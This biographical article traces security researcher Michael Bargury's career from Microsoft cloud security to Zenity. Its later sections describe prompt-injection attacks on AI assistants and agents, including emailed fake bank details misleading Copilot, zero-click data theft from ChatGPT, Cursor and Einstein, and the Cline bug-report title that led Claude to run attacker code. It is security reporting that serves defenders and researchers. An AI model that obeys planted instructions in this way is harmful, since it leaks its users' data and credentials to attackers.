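# Michael Bargury's career: from Microsoft cloud security to Zenity and AI agents

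## Microsoft cloud security and the founding of Zenity

Michael Bargury is an Israeli security researcher and co-founder and chief technology officer of Zenity, a company that sells software for controlling what AI agents do inside large businesses. He worked on cloud security at Microsoft until early 2021, when he and a colleague, Ben Kliger, left to start Zenity. In December 2026, F5, an American maker of networking and security software, agreed to buy the company. The reported price was about $700 million according to Otto's *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million* (2026) and $900 million according to Globes' *F5 to acquire Israeli cybersecurity co Zenity for $900m* (2026).

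Zenity's first product policed the small applications that office workers build for their own work. According to Globes, the founders started well before the generative AI boom of 2022. Software vendors later added language models to many of the tools used to build these applications. By then Bargury had spent a couple of years looking for ways to break those tools, and he went on to demonstrate attacks on AI assistants and agents. His career therefore shows fairly directly how much of AI agent security is new and how much comes from older problems with permissions and unsupervised software.

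### Some terms

Low-code and no-code tools let people build applications and automations from visual blocks, with little or no programming. SiliconANGLE's *Zenity raises $5M in seed funding* (2021) gave Salesforce and Microsoft's Power Platform as common examples, with drag-and-drop screens that let users build a working application in minutes. A citizen developer is an employee outside the software team who builds applications this way.

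A copilot is an AI assistant built into workplace software, while Copilot, capitalized and used with a product name, refers to Microsoft's own. In an AI agent, a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools such as email, files or a browser. As Otto notes, agents often do this with an employee's authority. That makes prompt injection a serious problem. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text that an AI system follows as if it were an instruction from its user. Kunal Anand, F5's chief product officer, gives the example of a calendar invitation containing a hidden instruction. The agent processes the invitation, follows the instruction and exposes files and passwords without anyone clicking on anything.

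Bargury leads the list for low-code tools at OWASP, a nonprofit foundation whose volunteers publish widely used lists of software security risks. *Michael Bargury*, his biography at Zenity's research arm, Zenity Labs, also mentions regular talks at Black Hat, DEF CON and RSAC. Black Hat is an annual Las Vegas event where researchers present new attacks to security professionals, and DEF CON is a bigger, more informal hacker convention held there the same week. RSAC, in San Francisco, is the security industry's main trade conference.

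### Military service, degree and posts at Microsoft

Bargury and Kliger both served in Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit. CTech's *Zenity comes out of stealth with $5 million Seed round* (2021) reported this when the company launched, and The Jerusalem Post's *Huge exit* repeated it when the company was sold. Bargury's role and dates in the unit are less certain. Stackforce's *Michael Bargury*, a page in a recruiting directory, lists him as a data analyst from October 2009 to October 2014. The Org's *Michael Bargury*, another directory page, gives a 2010 start and adds two team lead posts, one in cybersecurity and one in data analysis. Israeli men served about three years as conscripts at the time, so if the dates are roughly right, he stayed beyond his mandatory service.

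He holds a bachelor's degree in mathematics and computer science from Tel Aviv University, according to *Michael Bargury*, his author page at the security news site Dark Reading. Both directories date the degree to 2015–2018 and his start at Microsoft to 2015, so he would have studied and worked at the same time. Their agreement is weak evidence for these dates, since both pages probably draw on the same profile that Bargury wrote himself.

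The directories Stackforce and The Org list his three Microsoft jobs in opposite orders. Stackforce lists him as a product manager in security for Azure, Microsoft's cloud, from March 2015, a data scientist from August 2016, and a senior architect in the Azure Security CTO office from February 2018 to February 2021. Stackforce's order is almost certainly right, because Dark Reading's biography puts the architect job directly before Zenity, and it would be odd for someone to start as a senior architect and finish as a product manager. Online profiles usually list the newest job first, so a program that read one from the top down would produce The Org's mistake. Stackforce is the only source for the months, but Microsoft filed a patent application with his name on it in February 2020, which places him at the company in the last of the three periods.

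The CTO office seems to have been a place for starting new products. Microsoft's *Michal Braverman-Blumenstyk*, a profile of the company's security CTO, says she initiated two of its main security products, Sentinel and Defender for Cloud, and that her job is to find new areas of growth. Bargury has described his own work similarly. He told Pandey, in *Understanding Low-Code Programming with Michael Bargury*, that he was drawn to fields with "not a lot of certainties but a lot to discover", and that he spent his years at Microsoft getting new security products started.

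### What the products protected

According to Dark Reading's biography, Bargury founded and headed security product efforts for connected devices (the "internet of things", or IoT), APIs, infrastructure as code, Dynamics and confidential computing. A shorter biography, *Michael Bargury* from the training organisation SANS, lists only the first three. Speakers usually supply these biographies themselves, and "headed" can mean anything from running a large team to building a prototype, so they are better evidence of what he worked on than of how much of it he ran.

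Connected devices are the cameras, printers, sensors and factory controllers on a company's network. Microsoft described an investigation in which an attacker had used such devices to get a first foothold in corporate networks, and argued that security teams could have prevented the attacks if they had been able to identify, maintain and monitor the devices. Its product for this was Azure Security Center for IoT. According to Microsoft's *Azure Security Center for IoT in public preview*, customers could use it to find missing security settings across devices and cloud, for example by checking which network ports a device leaves open or whether a database is encrypted. A colleague's work gives some support for Bargury's part in this area. Gal Malka, who shares three Microsoft patents with him, led the development of Azure IoT security products, according to Zenity Labs' *Gal Malka*, and later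 followed him to Zenity to run software engineering.

An API is the interface through which one program requests data or actions from another. Because the caller is a program rather than a person, security depends on checking which program is calling and limiting what it may request. With infrastructure as code, engineers describe their servers, networks and permissions in text files, and a tool builds everything from those files. One wrong line, such as one that opens a storage folder to the whole internet, is repeated in every copy the tool builds. A security product for infrastructure as code scans the files and flags such mistakes before anything goes live.

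Confidential computing addresses the narrower problem of protecting data while it is being processed. Cloud providers routinely encrypt data on disk and in transit, but a processor normally has to decrypt data to work on it, and someone with control of the machine could read it then. Confidential computing keeps the data inside a protected region of the hardware that even the cloud operator cannot read.

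Dynamics is the only one of the five that is a set of business applications, for sales, customer service and finance, rather than infrastructure. It is also the closest to what Bargury did next, because many Dynamics applications share a data store with Power Platform, Microsoft's low-code toolset, and business staff often customise them. No source connects this work to the idea for Zenity, but it would have given him a close view of citizen development from inside a security team.

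### The patents

Bargury's Dark Reading biography also credits him with 15 patents. His page in Trea's patent index, *Michael Zeev Bargury*, lists 14 granted US patents, 13 belonging to Microsoft and one to Zenity, and 15 published applications. The biography's figure is probably the number of applications. One of these, a Microsoft filing on monitoring devices by grouping them, has no matching grant.

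Judging by the titles, about half of the Microsoft patents concern configuration, such as what a firewall lets through, which open ports a machine doesn't need, and who can access which resource. *Least-Privilege Resource Permission Management* (Bargury and Malka, 2022) has the clearest link to his later work. It addresses the problem of cloud customers granting overly broad permissions. An administrator gives an account or application a broad role because it is quick and nothing breaks, and the excess access remains until someone misuses it. "Least privilege" is the old security principle that everything should have only the access it needs, but it is hard to determine what thousands of accounts need without cutting somebody off from their work.

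Their method starts with a graph of everything in a customer's cloud directory. The nodes are identities (user accounts, groups, applications), permissions, and resources such as databases or virtual machines. One type of edge records what an identity is allowed to do, and another records what it has done, for instance that account A read database B five times in the past week. The software then takes random walks through the graph and feeds the resulting paths to word2vec, a model designed to learn the meaning of words from the words around them. Here it represents each identity as a point in a numerical space and places identities that behave alike near each other. The similarity of two identities is the inverse of the distance between their points.

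The software then uses each identity's own history, and the histories of similar identities and peers, to predict what permissions it will need. It compares the prediction with the identity's current permissions, works out the minimum it needs, and reassigns the role. Other people's histories are useful because someone who closes the books once a year may not have touched the accounts database for months, and a rule that removed every unused permission would lock them out in the week they needed it. But relying on those histories also means that if everyone in a department has too much access and uses it, the method will treat that access as normal.

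This patent and two other Microsoft patents show that Bargury worked on identity security there, though his biographies don't mention it. Patent Leaderboard's *Michael Zeev Bargury* lists the other two, which cover generating access control policies automatically and checking password rules privately. There is no evidence that he headed an identity product.

Bargury and Kliger are among the seven inventors named on a 2021 European Patent Office patent, *Increasing Security of Network Resources Utilizing Virtual Honeypots*. It describes a system that gives each resource on a network an initial vulnerability score, then trains a model on those scores and activity records to predict which resources are vulnerable.

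Kliger is a co-inventor on eight of the 13 Microsoft patents. The earliest joint applications were published in December 2018. US applications normally stay confidential for 18 months, so he and Bargury were probably inventing together by mid-2017, nearly four years before they founded Zenity.

### The founding of Zenity

Kliger gave his account in *Following in the footsteps of Wiz*, a May 2026 profile in Globes. After Unit 8200, he worked for the Prime Minister's Office, the consulting firm Deloitte and a security startup. He then joined Microsoft as a product manager in cloud security because he wanted to see a large American corporation from the inside before starting something himself. His managers there included Assaf Rappaport and Yinon Costica, who later founded the cloud security company Wiz. In 2021, after five and a half years, he left and "started thinking with Michael Bargury,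 who worked with me" about a company. Kliger recalled that it was a crazy year in high tech and that they had funding within a few months.

The other dates fit this. According to Stackforce, Bargury left Microsoft in February 2021 and started at Zenity in April. Zenity's own timeline also begins in April 2021, with the "launch" of its platform. The platform was almost certainly unfinished then, because the same timeline dates its general availability to January 2022. The company came out of stealth in November 2021 with $5 million in seed money.

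Both founders say the idea came from what they saw at Microsoft. In Pulse 2.0's *Zenity*, an interview from about three years after the founding, Kliger recalled employees across the company using business tools to make apps and automations outside the IT department's view. Many of these had access to sensitive internal data and were badly configured, and Microsoft, which sold one of the leading low-code platforms, was having trouble securing them. In an earlier joint interview, also published by Pulse 2.0 as *Zenity*, the founders said that letting every business user build apps introduced security risks and broke compliance rules, but forbidding it held back the business. Security teams were not going to win support for a ban, which left room for a product that monitored the work while employees kept building.

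The founders told these stories to promote their company, after it had found customers, but there is a technical reason to take the gap seriously. Ordinary application security depends on code passing through known checkpoints. Programmers store source code in a shared repository, a scanner checks it for flaws, colleagues review it, and an automated pipeline releases it. A citizen developer skips all of these steps, usually without knowing they exist. Suppose someone in finance connects a web form to a spreadsheet of supplier bank details and has the tool email the results. There is little or no source code to scan and no release to approve, and the security team has no particular reason to know the automation exists. Pulse 2.0's joint interview makes the same point, that code-based security tools lose much of their relevance when the whole purpose of the platform is to hide the code.

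Customers also tended to assume that the platform's vendor handled security. Kliger complained to CTech in 2021 that companies were adopting low-code heavily without understanding "their part in the shared responsibility model". Under that model, which is standard in cloud computing, the provider secures the platform and the customer secures what it builds on it. Even if Power Platform itself had no bugs, the finance worker's form would still be open to anyone with the link.

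Zenity's first product assessed each application's business logic, security settings, permissions and data flows, according to SiliconANGLE. It also scanned the application's components continuously for policy violations and let a company write rules that it then enforced automatically. CTech reported that it looked for risky third-party components as well. The approach has much in common with Bargury's Microsoft work, especially in its attention to settings and to who can access what. The single Zenity patent, which he shares with Kliger, is on analysing data flows across several applications at once, and its publication date suggests that they filed it around the end of 2021.

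The size of the gap in practice is harder to establish, because the figures come from the company. Kliger told Pulse 2.0 that Zenity's biggest customer, a Fortune 100 technology firm, had about a million apps, automations, bots, copilots and agents under management, and that it found 90,000 vulnerabilities among them and dealt with 80,000 within three months. He did not say how serious they were. He listed mundane causes: misconfigurations, risky default settings that builders had left unchanged, and guest users with privileged access to internal data.

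## Low-code security: the OWASP list and the talks of 2022 and 2023

Low-code applications usually run on the login of whoever built them, and Bargury's public work in 2022 and 2023 kept returning to this weakness. *Credential Sharing as a Service* (Bargury, 2022) explained how it arises, using an expense application as an example.

### How an app passes on its maker's login

Suppose a company keeps its expense reports in a database that only a few people in finance can open. One of them builds an app so that colleagues can file expenses through a form. The app has to write to the database, and the proper way to allow this is to request a separate account for the app. Her manager, her manager's manager and the database's owner may all have to approve the request, which can take weeks. It is quicker for her to log in to the database once through the low-code platform. The platform keeps the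 resulting token, which stands in for her password, and uses it again whenever anyone runs the app.

She then shares the app with the whole company. A salesman who files a taxi receipt never sees her password, but his request reaches the database under her name and with her permissions. The form only lets him submit a report. But platforms commonly store the login as a separate object, called a connection, which users can share. Sometimes sharing the app also shares the connection, without the maker realising it. The salesman can then skip the form and use the connection directly to read everyone's expense reports, and to change or delete them if she can. He doesn't need to steal a password or exploit a bug, and the database's logs attribute his actions to the finance employee.

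The platforms do this through OAuth, the standard behind the pop-ups that ask whether an app may access your account. An app can have its own identity, which administrators can monitor, restrict and revoke, or it can act on behalf of the logged-in user, which is meant to last only while that person is using the app. Many services allow only the second option, so platforms save the access token and keep using it after the maker has logged off. Tokens are supposed to expire quickly to prevent this, but Bargury says most services issue tokens that last 12 months.

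A shared login can also be hard to revoke. Bargury (2022), in *Watch Out for User Impersonation in Low-Code/No-Code Apps*, described a case at a multinational consumer company, with some details changed. A customer care employee he called Jane built an app that showed colleagues the history of the customers they were helping. It had hundreds of users within a month. Then a security analyst got an alert that someone seemed to be copying the entire customer database from addresses all over the company, always as Jane. The company took the app down, and Jane rebuilt it so that each user logged in as themselves.

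Two weeks later the alert came back. Sharing the first version of the app had also given users access to Jane's connection. Several had found it and were running their own queries on the full database because they thought they were supposed to. The incident ended only when the company deleted the connection.

### The Dark Reading column

Both articles belong to a column that Bargury wrote for Dark Reading. Zenity announced the column in May 2022 and called that month's article his first, but Dark Reading had published his *Addressing the Low-Code Security Elephant in the Room* (2021) the month Zenity came out of stealth. That earlier article discussed how shared responsibility applies to low-code. A company that runs the platform on its own servers has to secure everything, while one that uses only the built-in parts of a cloud platform still has to get the application's logic, settings and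 permissions right.

Even a component the vendor supplies can be unsafe if misused. Bargury and his colleagues found that some common components for querying databases allowed only restricted queries, while others gave builders more freedom. If a builder used the freer ones carelessly, an attacker could inject database commands through an ordinary input field.

Bargury's *You Can't Opt Out of Citizen Development* (May 2022) describes a logistics company whose security chief had told him that it would never allow citizen development. A few months later, the security chief had found marketing staff using a no-code automation tool, a business team building on Salesforce, and employees across the company making apps inside Microsoft Teams. Bargury argued that companies don't get to choose, because vendors now build these tools into software that employees already have. He quoted Microsoft's figure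 that 97% of Fortune 500 companies used its low-code platform, though that figure doesn't measure how heavily they used it.

Bargury's *3 Ways No-Code Developers Can Shoot Themselves in the Foot* (2022) gives more specific cases. At a large IT vendor, someone in HR built an app for the annual charity drive that stored employees' credit card numbers in plain text, where everyone in the company's Microsoft directory, including contractors, could read them. A security team member noticed the problem while signing up to donate. At a retailer, a customer care team sent customer data to an outside supplier over an unencrypted connection for almost a year. Bargury also reported that employees at companies of all sizes were building automations to copy their work email to personal accounts because security software blocked ordinary forwarding.

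He anonymised these stories, so nobody can check them, and he was selling a product for the problem they describe. They're still plausible, because none of them depends on an unusual mistake. The column was still running in December 2024, when Bargury (2024), in *Citizen Development Moves Too Fast for Its Own Good*, argued for sometimes building more slowly to get a safer product. This was more cautious than his 2022 advice that security teams should embrace low-code and guide it.

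### The OWASP list

The shared login is also the first entry in the OWASP Low-Code/No-Code Top 10, a list of security risks from a project Bargury led. OWASP's *LCNC-SEC-01*, on "account impersonation", gives it the highest rating for how common, easy to exploit and damaging it is. It recommends giving each application a dedicated account with as few permissions as possible, and keeping records that show who was behind each action.

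The second entry, authorization misuse, covers connections that are shared with too many people or grant too much access. The other eight cover data leaks, weak authentication, bad settings, injection attacks, untrusted components, poorly stored secrets, forgotten applications and missing logs. About half of the ten are adapted from OWASP's much older list for web applications, while the first two are more specific to low-code.

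The list existed by August 2022, when Bargury cited it in the abstract of a DEF CON talk. The announcement for a January 2023 webcast, Bargury's *OWASP Top 10 Security Risks for Low-code/No-code* (2023), still called it new and mentioned research based on scans of more than 100,000 applications, presumably Zenity's. OWASP's *Methodology and Data* describes a procedure in which volunteers submit data and real cases, then review a draft before each release. But OWASP names Zenity as the project's only sponsor and, on the project's page, asks outside organisations for data on how common the risks are. Zenity's data and Bargury's judgement therefore probably influenced the ranking considerably, although the five named contributors include Ory Segal of Palo Alto Networks and Don Willits of Microsoft.

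The entry on bad settings has better independent evidence. In 2021 the security firm UpGuard found about 38 million records, including Social Security numbers and vaccination data, exposed through websites built with Microsoft's Power Apps. The sites' builders had turned on a data feed without knowing that its permission check was off by default.

OWASP recounts that leak in the list's successor, the Top 10 for Citizen Development, which also covers AI coding tools and AI agents. The new list is undated but cites sources from as late as August 2025. It keeps all the old categories but merges two to make room for a new first entry, "blind trust", which means accepting whatever a tool produces without checking it. Account impersonation is now second, and its main example has hardly changed. In a newer example, an employee gives an AI coding assistant a personal access key, and the assistant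 writes the key into a script. Colleagues who copy the script get the employee's administrator access, much as the users of the expense app did.

Bargury has probably handed over leadership of the OWASP low-code list. The Security Champions Podcast introduced him as its leader in March 2024, and his Zenity Labs biography still describes him that way. But the biography seems outdated, since it uses the list's old name and describes Zenity as it was before AI agents. The newer document lists no leader, only Kayla Underkoffler, a Zenity colleague, and Shauna Rathbun as contributors, and Bargury as one of five reviewers.

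Zenity's part in later AI standards is easier to trace than Bargury's. According to Infosecurity Magazine's short profile *Kayla Underkoffler*, Underkoffler contributes to OWASP's generative AI security project and led work on entries in its separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications. Intel Capital's *Zenity Raises $38M Series B Funding Round to Secure Agentic AI* credits the company, without naming Bargury, with a GenAI Attacks Matrix, a catalogue of attacks on generative AI. His biographies at Zenity Labs and Dark Reading list no role in OWASP's AI projects or in MITRE ATLAS, a widely used public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. His documented standards work is on the low-code list and its successor.

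### The talks of 2022 and 2023

Bargury's *Talk Materials* (2022) lists 27 talks between August 2022 and October 2023, many of them repeats under new titles. The first two were at DEF CON on 13 August 2022.

In *No-Code Malware*, Bargury claimed that an attacker could run malicious software through Power Automate, the automation tool that Microsoft ships with Windows 11. Companies use it to send routine tasks to employees' computers and collect the results. Bargury showed that someone who had already broken into a computer could put it under the control of an outside account and send it instructions through Microsoft's service. His demonstrations included ransomware and the theft of login tokens. He told WIRED (2022) that such an attack would be hard to detect because Microsoft had built and signed every program involved.

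Microsoft played down the finding. A spokesperson told WIRED that the technique relied on a "hypothetical scenario where a system is already compromised" and could not break into an updated, protected machine. Bargury's point was about what an intruder can do after breaking in. In 2020 Microsoft's own investigators had described an attacker inside a customer's network who used an earlier version of the same tool to automate stealing data. Microsoft also contacted Bargury before the talk to say that administrators can restrict which accounts use Power Automate on a device. He replied that this works only if a company applies the setting consistently, which many don't.

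The talk also led to power-pwn, an open-source tool that Bargury released so that red teams, who attack their own company with its permission, could try the technique. Releasing it also helps attackers, but defenders can use it to check whether their settings work. *All You Need Is Guest*, a later talk at BSidesTLV in Tel Aviv, described power-pwn as a broader toolset for testing the security of Microsoft 365. Bargury then extended it to look for AI agents.

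*Low Code High Risk*, the other DEF CON talk, covered low-code platforms in general rather than one tool. Bargury argued that an attacker could use them at every stage of a break-in, from taking over an account to leaving a backdoor and exporting data automatically. He also claimed that an attacker could move between systems and gain privileges with "zero network traffic". This makes sense if the attacker uses a connection that somebody has shared, because the platform then contacts the other system from the cloud and the company's network monitors have nothing to record. Bargury said these techniques had been found "in the wild" and released a tool that looks for such openings.

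The following month, Zenity (2022) disclosed a flaw in Zapier, a popular automation service, that let any user take control of the environment in which a company's custom code ran, including code belonging to administrators. This was an ordinary bug, which Zenity's researchers found in March and Zapier fixed by August. A vendor can't fix shared logins in the same way, because customers share them with a feature that works as designed.

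He presented "Credential Sharing as a Service" at an OWASP conference in Dublin in February 2023 and at RSAC that April. He took the title from his column, and the abstract in his *Quick Look* is close to the one for "Low Code High Risk". The talk again covered how attackers abuse low-code apps at each stage of a break-in, but for an audience with more managers and fewer hackers.

Bargury's talk "All You Need Is Guest", at Black Hat on 10 August 2023, applied the same idea to outsiders. Companies give guest accounts to suppliers and advisers who need to join a Teams channel or open a few shared files. The Register's *Microsoft 365 guests + Power Apps = security nightmare* (2023) reported that these accounts were much less secure than Microsoft's customers had reason to believe. Employees had shared Power Apps connections with everyone in the company's directory, including guests. Guests don't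 normally have a Power Apps licence, but Bargury found this easy to get around. He then used undocumented interfaces to bypass other limits and reach company databases, all with Microsoft's default settings. *Rogue Azure AD Guests Can Steal Data via Power Apps* (2023), Dark Reading's preview of the talk, attributed the problem to loose guest settings combined with overshared connections.

Microsoft was more cooperative this time. By Bargury's account, in late June 2023 he reported a way around its data loss prevention rules, which are meant to stop apps moving data where it shouldn't go. Microsoft acknowledged the problem two weeks later but did not issue a CVE, the public identifier for a software flaw, because the problem was in a cloud service. Its staff then worked with him to add their recommended protections to his slides. Bargury thanked them but said the underlying problem, credential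 sharing, remained. Data loss prevention rules block particular connectors, and no company will block a useful one just because employees share logins through it.

On a slide in his 2023 talk *All You Need Is Guest*, Bargury noted that business users were now building apps with low-code tools and generative AI together.

### A development process for citizen developers

Bargury made his main proposal for defence in 2024, when he and Willits presented a secure development process for citizen developers at BlueHat, Microsoft's security conference. He returned to the subject at RSAC in 2025. A company can't simply put citizen developers' apps through the same checkpoints as professional code, because with thousands of small apps the review queue would never clear, and employees would go back to working around IT.

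The checks therefore have to be mostly automatic and built into the platform, with people reviewing the few apps that seem risky. Bargury had already suggested training for business users, guardrails, monitoring, and reviews of risky applications in his columns. OWASP's citizen development list adds safe default settings, a library of approved components, and an automatic check before release.

The available evidence that this works comes from the companies involved. *Securing Citizen Developers* (Underkoffler, 2025), a summary of a conference talk, cites a 90% reduction in risk from a joint case study by Microsoft and Zenity, which presumably grew out of the same collaboration. That figure depends heavily on what counts as risk. If it means the number of flagged apps, changing one bad default could clear thousands of them in a day without fixing the few most dangerous apps.

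Still, an automatic check for embedded logins could have caught Jane's app when she first shared it, before hundreds of colleagues depended on it. Training might have been enough in her case, since she had tried to limit what each user could see. It would do much less to stop the employees who copied work email to personal accounts, because they were deliberately getting around a rule.

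## From copilots to agents: research and arguments since 2024

An AI agent acts with someone else's access, which was also the expense app's main weakness. The app used its maker's login, while an assistant such as Microsoft 365 Copilot uses the access of the employee who is asking. The app's users had to look for the connection behind it, but an attacker may be able to steer an assistant through prompt injection just by emailing its user.

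In *AI Has Your Business Data*, Bargury (2023) wrote that no-code had lowered the barrier to building applications and that AI would "completely eliminate it". His old target, low-code tools, soon overlapped with his new one, AI, because Copilot Studio, which companies use to build their own AI agents, is a low-code tool from Microsoft.

### The 2024 talks

Bargury gave two talks at Black Hat in August 2024. In "15 Ways to Break Your Copilot", he showed how people could unwittingly build Copilot Studio bots that leaked data. According to Zenity, CopilotHunter, a tool he presented there, searches the internet for publicly reachable bots and sends them many varied and AI-generated inputs to extract company data.

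"Living off Microsoft Copilot", the next day, was about the assistant built into Word, Teams and other Microsoft 365 software. The title adapts "living off the land", a security term for attacking a system with tools already present on it. Zenity Labs' *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* credits three of the six recorded demonstrations to Tamir Ishay Sharbat, two to Lana Salameh and one to Gal Malka, all colleagues of Bargury.

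Three of the six began after an attacker had broken into an employee's account. LOLCopilot, a new module of power-pwn, used Copilot to find the victim's closest collaborators and write each of them a phishing email in the victim's style. In *Microsoft's AI Copilot can be weaponized as an 'automated phishing machine'*, Lazzaro (2024) noted that the attacker first needed access to an account, but said that Copilot then let an intruder work much faster.

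The other three began outside the company. In one, an attacker emailed false bank details to an employee who later asked Copilot for a supplier's account number. Copilot gave the attacker's number while citing the genuine file. Bargury called such attacks "remote Copilot execution", after remote code execution, in which an outsider runs code on someone else's machine. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", covered the talk on his blog and noted that a demonstration of data theft still needed the user to click a link.

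Microsoft said it appreciated the work and was addressing the problems with Bargury. In Schwartz (2024), *How to Weaponize Microsoft Copilot for Cyberattackers*, Bargury said Microsoft was "working really hard" and that his team had found ten security mechanisms inside Copilot. He doubted these mechanisms would catch a single well-aimed message, and said he knew of no ready-made product that would. His company sold security for Copilot, so he stood to benefit from that gap.

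### The 2025 attacks

Bargury and Sharbat returned to Black Hat in August 2025 to present "AI Enterprise Compromise", which covered six products. Bargury's post *Pwn the Enterprise* (2025) lists the attacks. SecurityWeek's *Major Enterprise AI Assistants Can Be Abused for Data Theft, Manipulation* also reports later replies from Google and Salesforce.

| Product | Entry point | Consequence | Vendor's response in 2025 |
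|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A file shared to the victim's Google Drive | Theft of access keys from the Drive; false memories that affected later conversations | OpenAI blocked the injection and paid $1,111 |
| Copilot Studio | A message to an agent open to the internet | Theft of the customer records the agent could read | Microsoft blocked the injection and paid $8,000 |
| Cursor, an AI code editor | A support request that automatically became a ticket in Jira, a task tracker | Theft of passwords and keys from a developer's computer | Cursor called it a known issue and told users to connect only trusted sources |
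| Salesforce Einstein | A public web form that opened a customer case | Customer emails rerouted through the attacker's server | Salesforce said it fixed the flaw on 11 July 2025 |
| Google Gemini | An email or calendar invitation | False bank details or a phishing link in Gemini's answer | Google closed the report, then said new layered defences fixed this type of issue |
| Microsoft Copilot | An email or calendar invitation | The same as for Gemini | Microsoft closed the report |

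Bargury called the first four zero-click attacks. The victim had to use the assistant, such as by asking Einstein about recent cases, but did not have to make a mistake. He classified the Gemini and Copilot attacks as one-click because the user had to act on the bad answer.

The Copilot Studio demonstration attacked a replica of a customer service agent that Microsoft had advertised as McKinsey's. According to CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*, Zenity built the replica and connected it to a test database, so no McKinsey data leaked. To see how many real agents might be open to the same approach, the team scanned the internet with power-pwn, the tool Bargury had begun for low-code work, and found more than 3,500 that anyone could reach. Many companies want the public to use their agents, and some of the 3,500 may have held nothing private.

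Zenity told SecurityWeek that the vendors had marked every flaw "won't fix" except those in ChatGPT and Copilot Studio. This was unfair to Salesforce, which had told Bargury that its engineers were already working on a fix. The ChatGPT and Copilot Studio flaws were fixed only in the narrow sense that the particular injection no longer worked.

These results are from the summer of 2025, and most of the specific attacks have probably stopped working, but researchers have kept finding others in the same products. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) described a way to steal emails and login codes through Microsoft 365 Copilot with one click. *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* (Embrace The Red, 2026), by the researcher Johann Rehberger, described a zero-click attack on Microsoft's Copilot products.

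### The claims to have been first

Bargury's biography for LABScon, a security research conference, credits him with "the first tangible attack on an enterprise AI system". The biography appears with the abstract of Bargury (2026), *PleaseFix*. Although the claim depends heavily on what "tangible" and "enterprise" mean, it is hard to defend.

*Not What You've Signed Up For* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) described how attackers could plant instructions in material that an AI system would later read, and demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat. Rehberger showed data theft from several commercial assistants the same year. In January 2024, seven months before Bargury's talk, he reported an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot to Microsoft, which he published a few weeks after the talk. According to tl;dr sec, a third team presented ConfusedPilot, which corrupts Copilot's answers with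 a planted document, during the same week of conferences as Bargury. Bargury's 2024 materials credit Rehberger with "the first AI RCE [remote code execution] AFAIK". The new parts of Bargury's talk seem to be the range of attacks on one widely used workplace product and the release of a tool for repeating them.

In 2025 he made a narrower claim, calling the results the first "full 0click compromise" of ChatGPT, Copilot Studio, Cursor and Einstein. He left out Microsoft 365 Copilot, and Aim Security had disclosed a zero-click theft of data from it two months earlier. The claim may well be true for the four products he named, although Rehberger had already planted false memories in ChatGPT in 2024.

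The LABScon biography also lists Bargury as co-lead of AIVSS, OWASP's system for scoring the severity of AI vulnerabilities, and as a core contributor to MITRE ATLAS. Neither role appears in his older biographies. If the listing is accurate, his standards work now extends well beyond low-code.

### Attacks by outsiders

Google told SecurityWeek in August 2025 that attackers rarely used prompt injection outside research. By then, Bargury had started investigating incidents as well as staging demonstrations.

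In July 2025 someone slipped a malicious prompt into Amazon Q, Amazon's AI coding assistant, and Amazon shipped it to users. After the news site 404 Media broke the story, Bargury pieced together a timeline from GH Archive, a public log of activity on the code-hosting site GitHub, which kept traces of deleted material. The attacker added the prompt on 13 July and, twenty minutes later, added code that fetched it only when Amazon built the release version, so that tests wouldn't catch it. The release went out on 17 July, and Amazon replaced it two days later. Amazon later confirmed Bargury's suspicion that the attacker had obtained a token with permission to change the code. He never found the June submission that the attacker claimed to have used to get in, and he listed it among his open questions.

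In January 2026 Bargury published *First Public Confirmation of Threat Actors Targeting AI Systems*, based on findings from two security firms, DefusedCyber and GreyNoise. GreyNoise had recorded 80,469 sessions in eleven days from two internet addresses used to search for badly configured routes to commercial AI models. The same addresses had previously been used to try to exploit known software flaws, so he inferred that they belonged to criminals, probably after money.

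That inference is reasonable, but the title overstates it. Whoever ran the scan was apparently looking for AI models to use at someone else's expense. That falls short of hijacking an agent, and the Amazon Q attacker had gone much further six months earlier, as Bargury's own posts show. The general trend is better supported. In a 2026 report, Google Threat Intelligence Group called AI "a high-value target for attacks".

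The incident involving Cline, another AI coding assistant, came closer to what Bargury had warned about. For eight hours on 17 February 2026, anyone who installed Cline's command-line tool also got OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. Cline used Anthropic's Claude to sort incoming bug reports, and the system pasted each report's title into Claude's instructions. An attacker filed a report with instructions in its title, got Claude to run outside code, and obtained the credentials for publishing Cline's software.

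Adnan Khan, a security researcher, discovered this flaw. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) used Raptor, an investigation tool built on Claude Code, to work out how someone else came to use it. Khan had tested his attack in a public repository, and the attacker copied it from there before Khan published anything. Bargury concluded that the attacker was probably a bug hunter making a point, because OpenClaw is legitimate software and the same account had earlier probed a repository that another company had set up for bug hunters.

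### AIjacking

Bargury made three arguments in 2025 about how to deal with these attacks. One was about the name "prompt injection", which deliberately echoes SQL injection, an old attack in which a website treats a visitor's input as a database command. In *AIjacking Goes Beyond Prompt Injection*, on his site, he acknowledges that the comparison helped security teams see that the problem was serious and theirs to deal with, and pointed AI researchers towards separating instructions from data.

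But programmers can now prevent SQL injection by using the right software library, so the name also suggests that a similar fix is coming, and that a well-behaved AI goes wrong only because it receives bad text. Bargury thinks the problem is the AI itself, which may pursue its user's goals, an attacker's or its own. An attacker can change those goals through a prompt, the agent's surroundings or its training data. Bargury proposed "AIjacking" because it names the outcome. Once the attacker has changed the goal, the agent works out for itself how to use its tools to reach it.

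A name for the outcome, such as "AIjacking," is more useful for deciding how much access to give an agent than for protecting one. Poisoned training data and a malicious email can have the same result, but filtering incoming email doesn't remove poisoned training data. The term also leaves out one of Bargury's own worries, that an agent might pursue its own goals without being hijacked. He still uses the older term, "prompt injection," for the attack throughout his analysis of the Cline incident.

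### Whether to publish injections

Security researchers normally report a flaw privately and give the vendor time to fix it. Another post on his site, *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, argues that this makes no sense for prompt injection because nobody can fix it. If a vendor blocks one prompt, researchers find another, often the same day, and users meanwhile believe they are safe.

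The post recommends treating injections like malware. When security companies find a new virus, they share a fingerprint of the file so that everyone can look out for it, rather than privately reporting the virus to Microsoft as a flaw in Windows. Researchers should still report mistakes in an agent's architecture privately, because a vendor can correct those.

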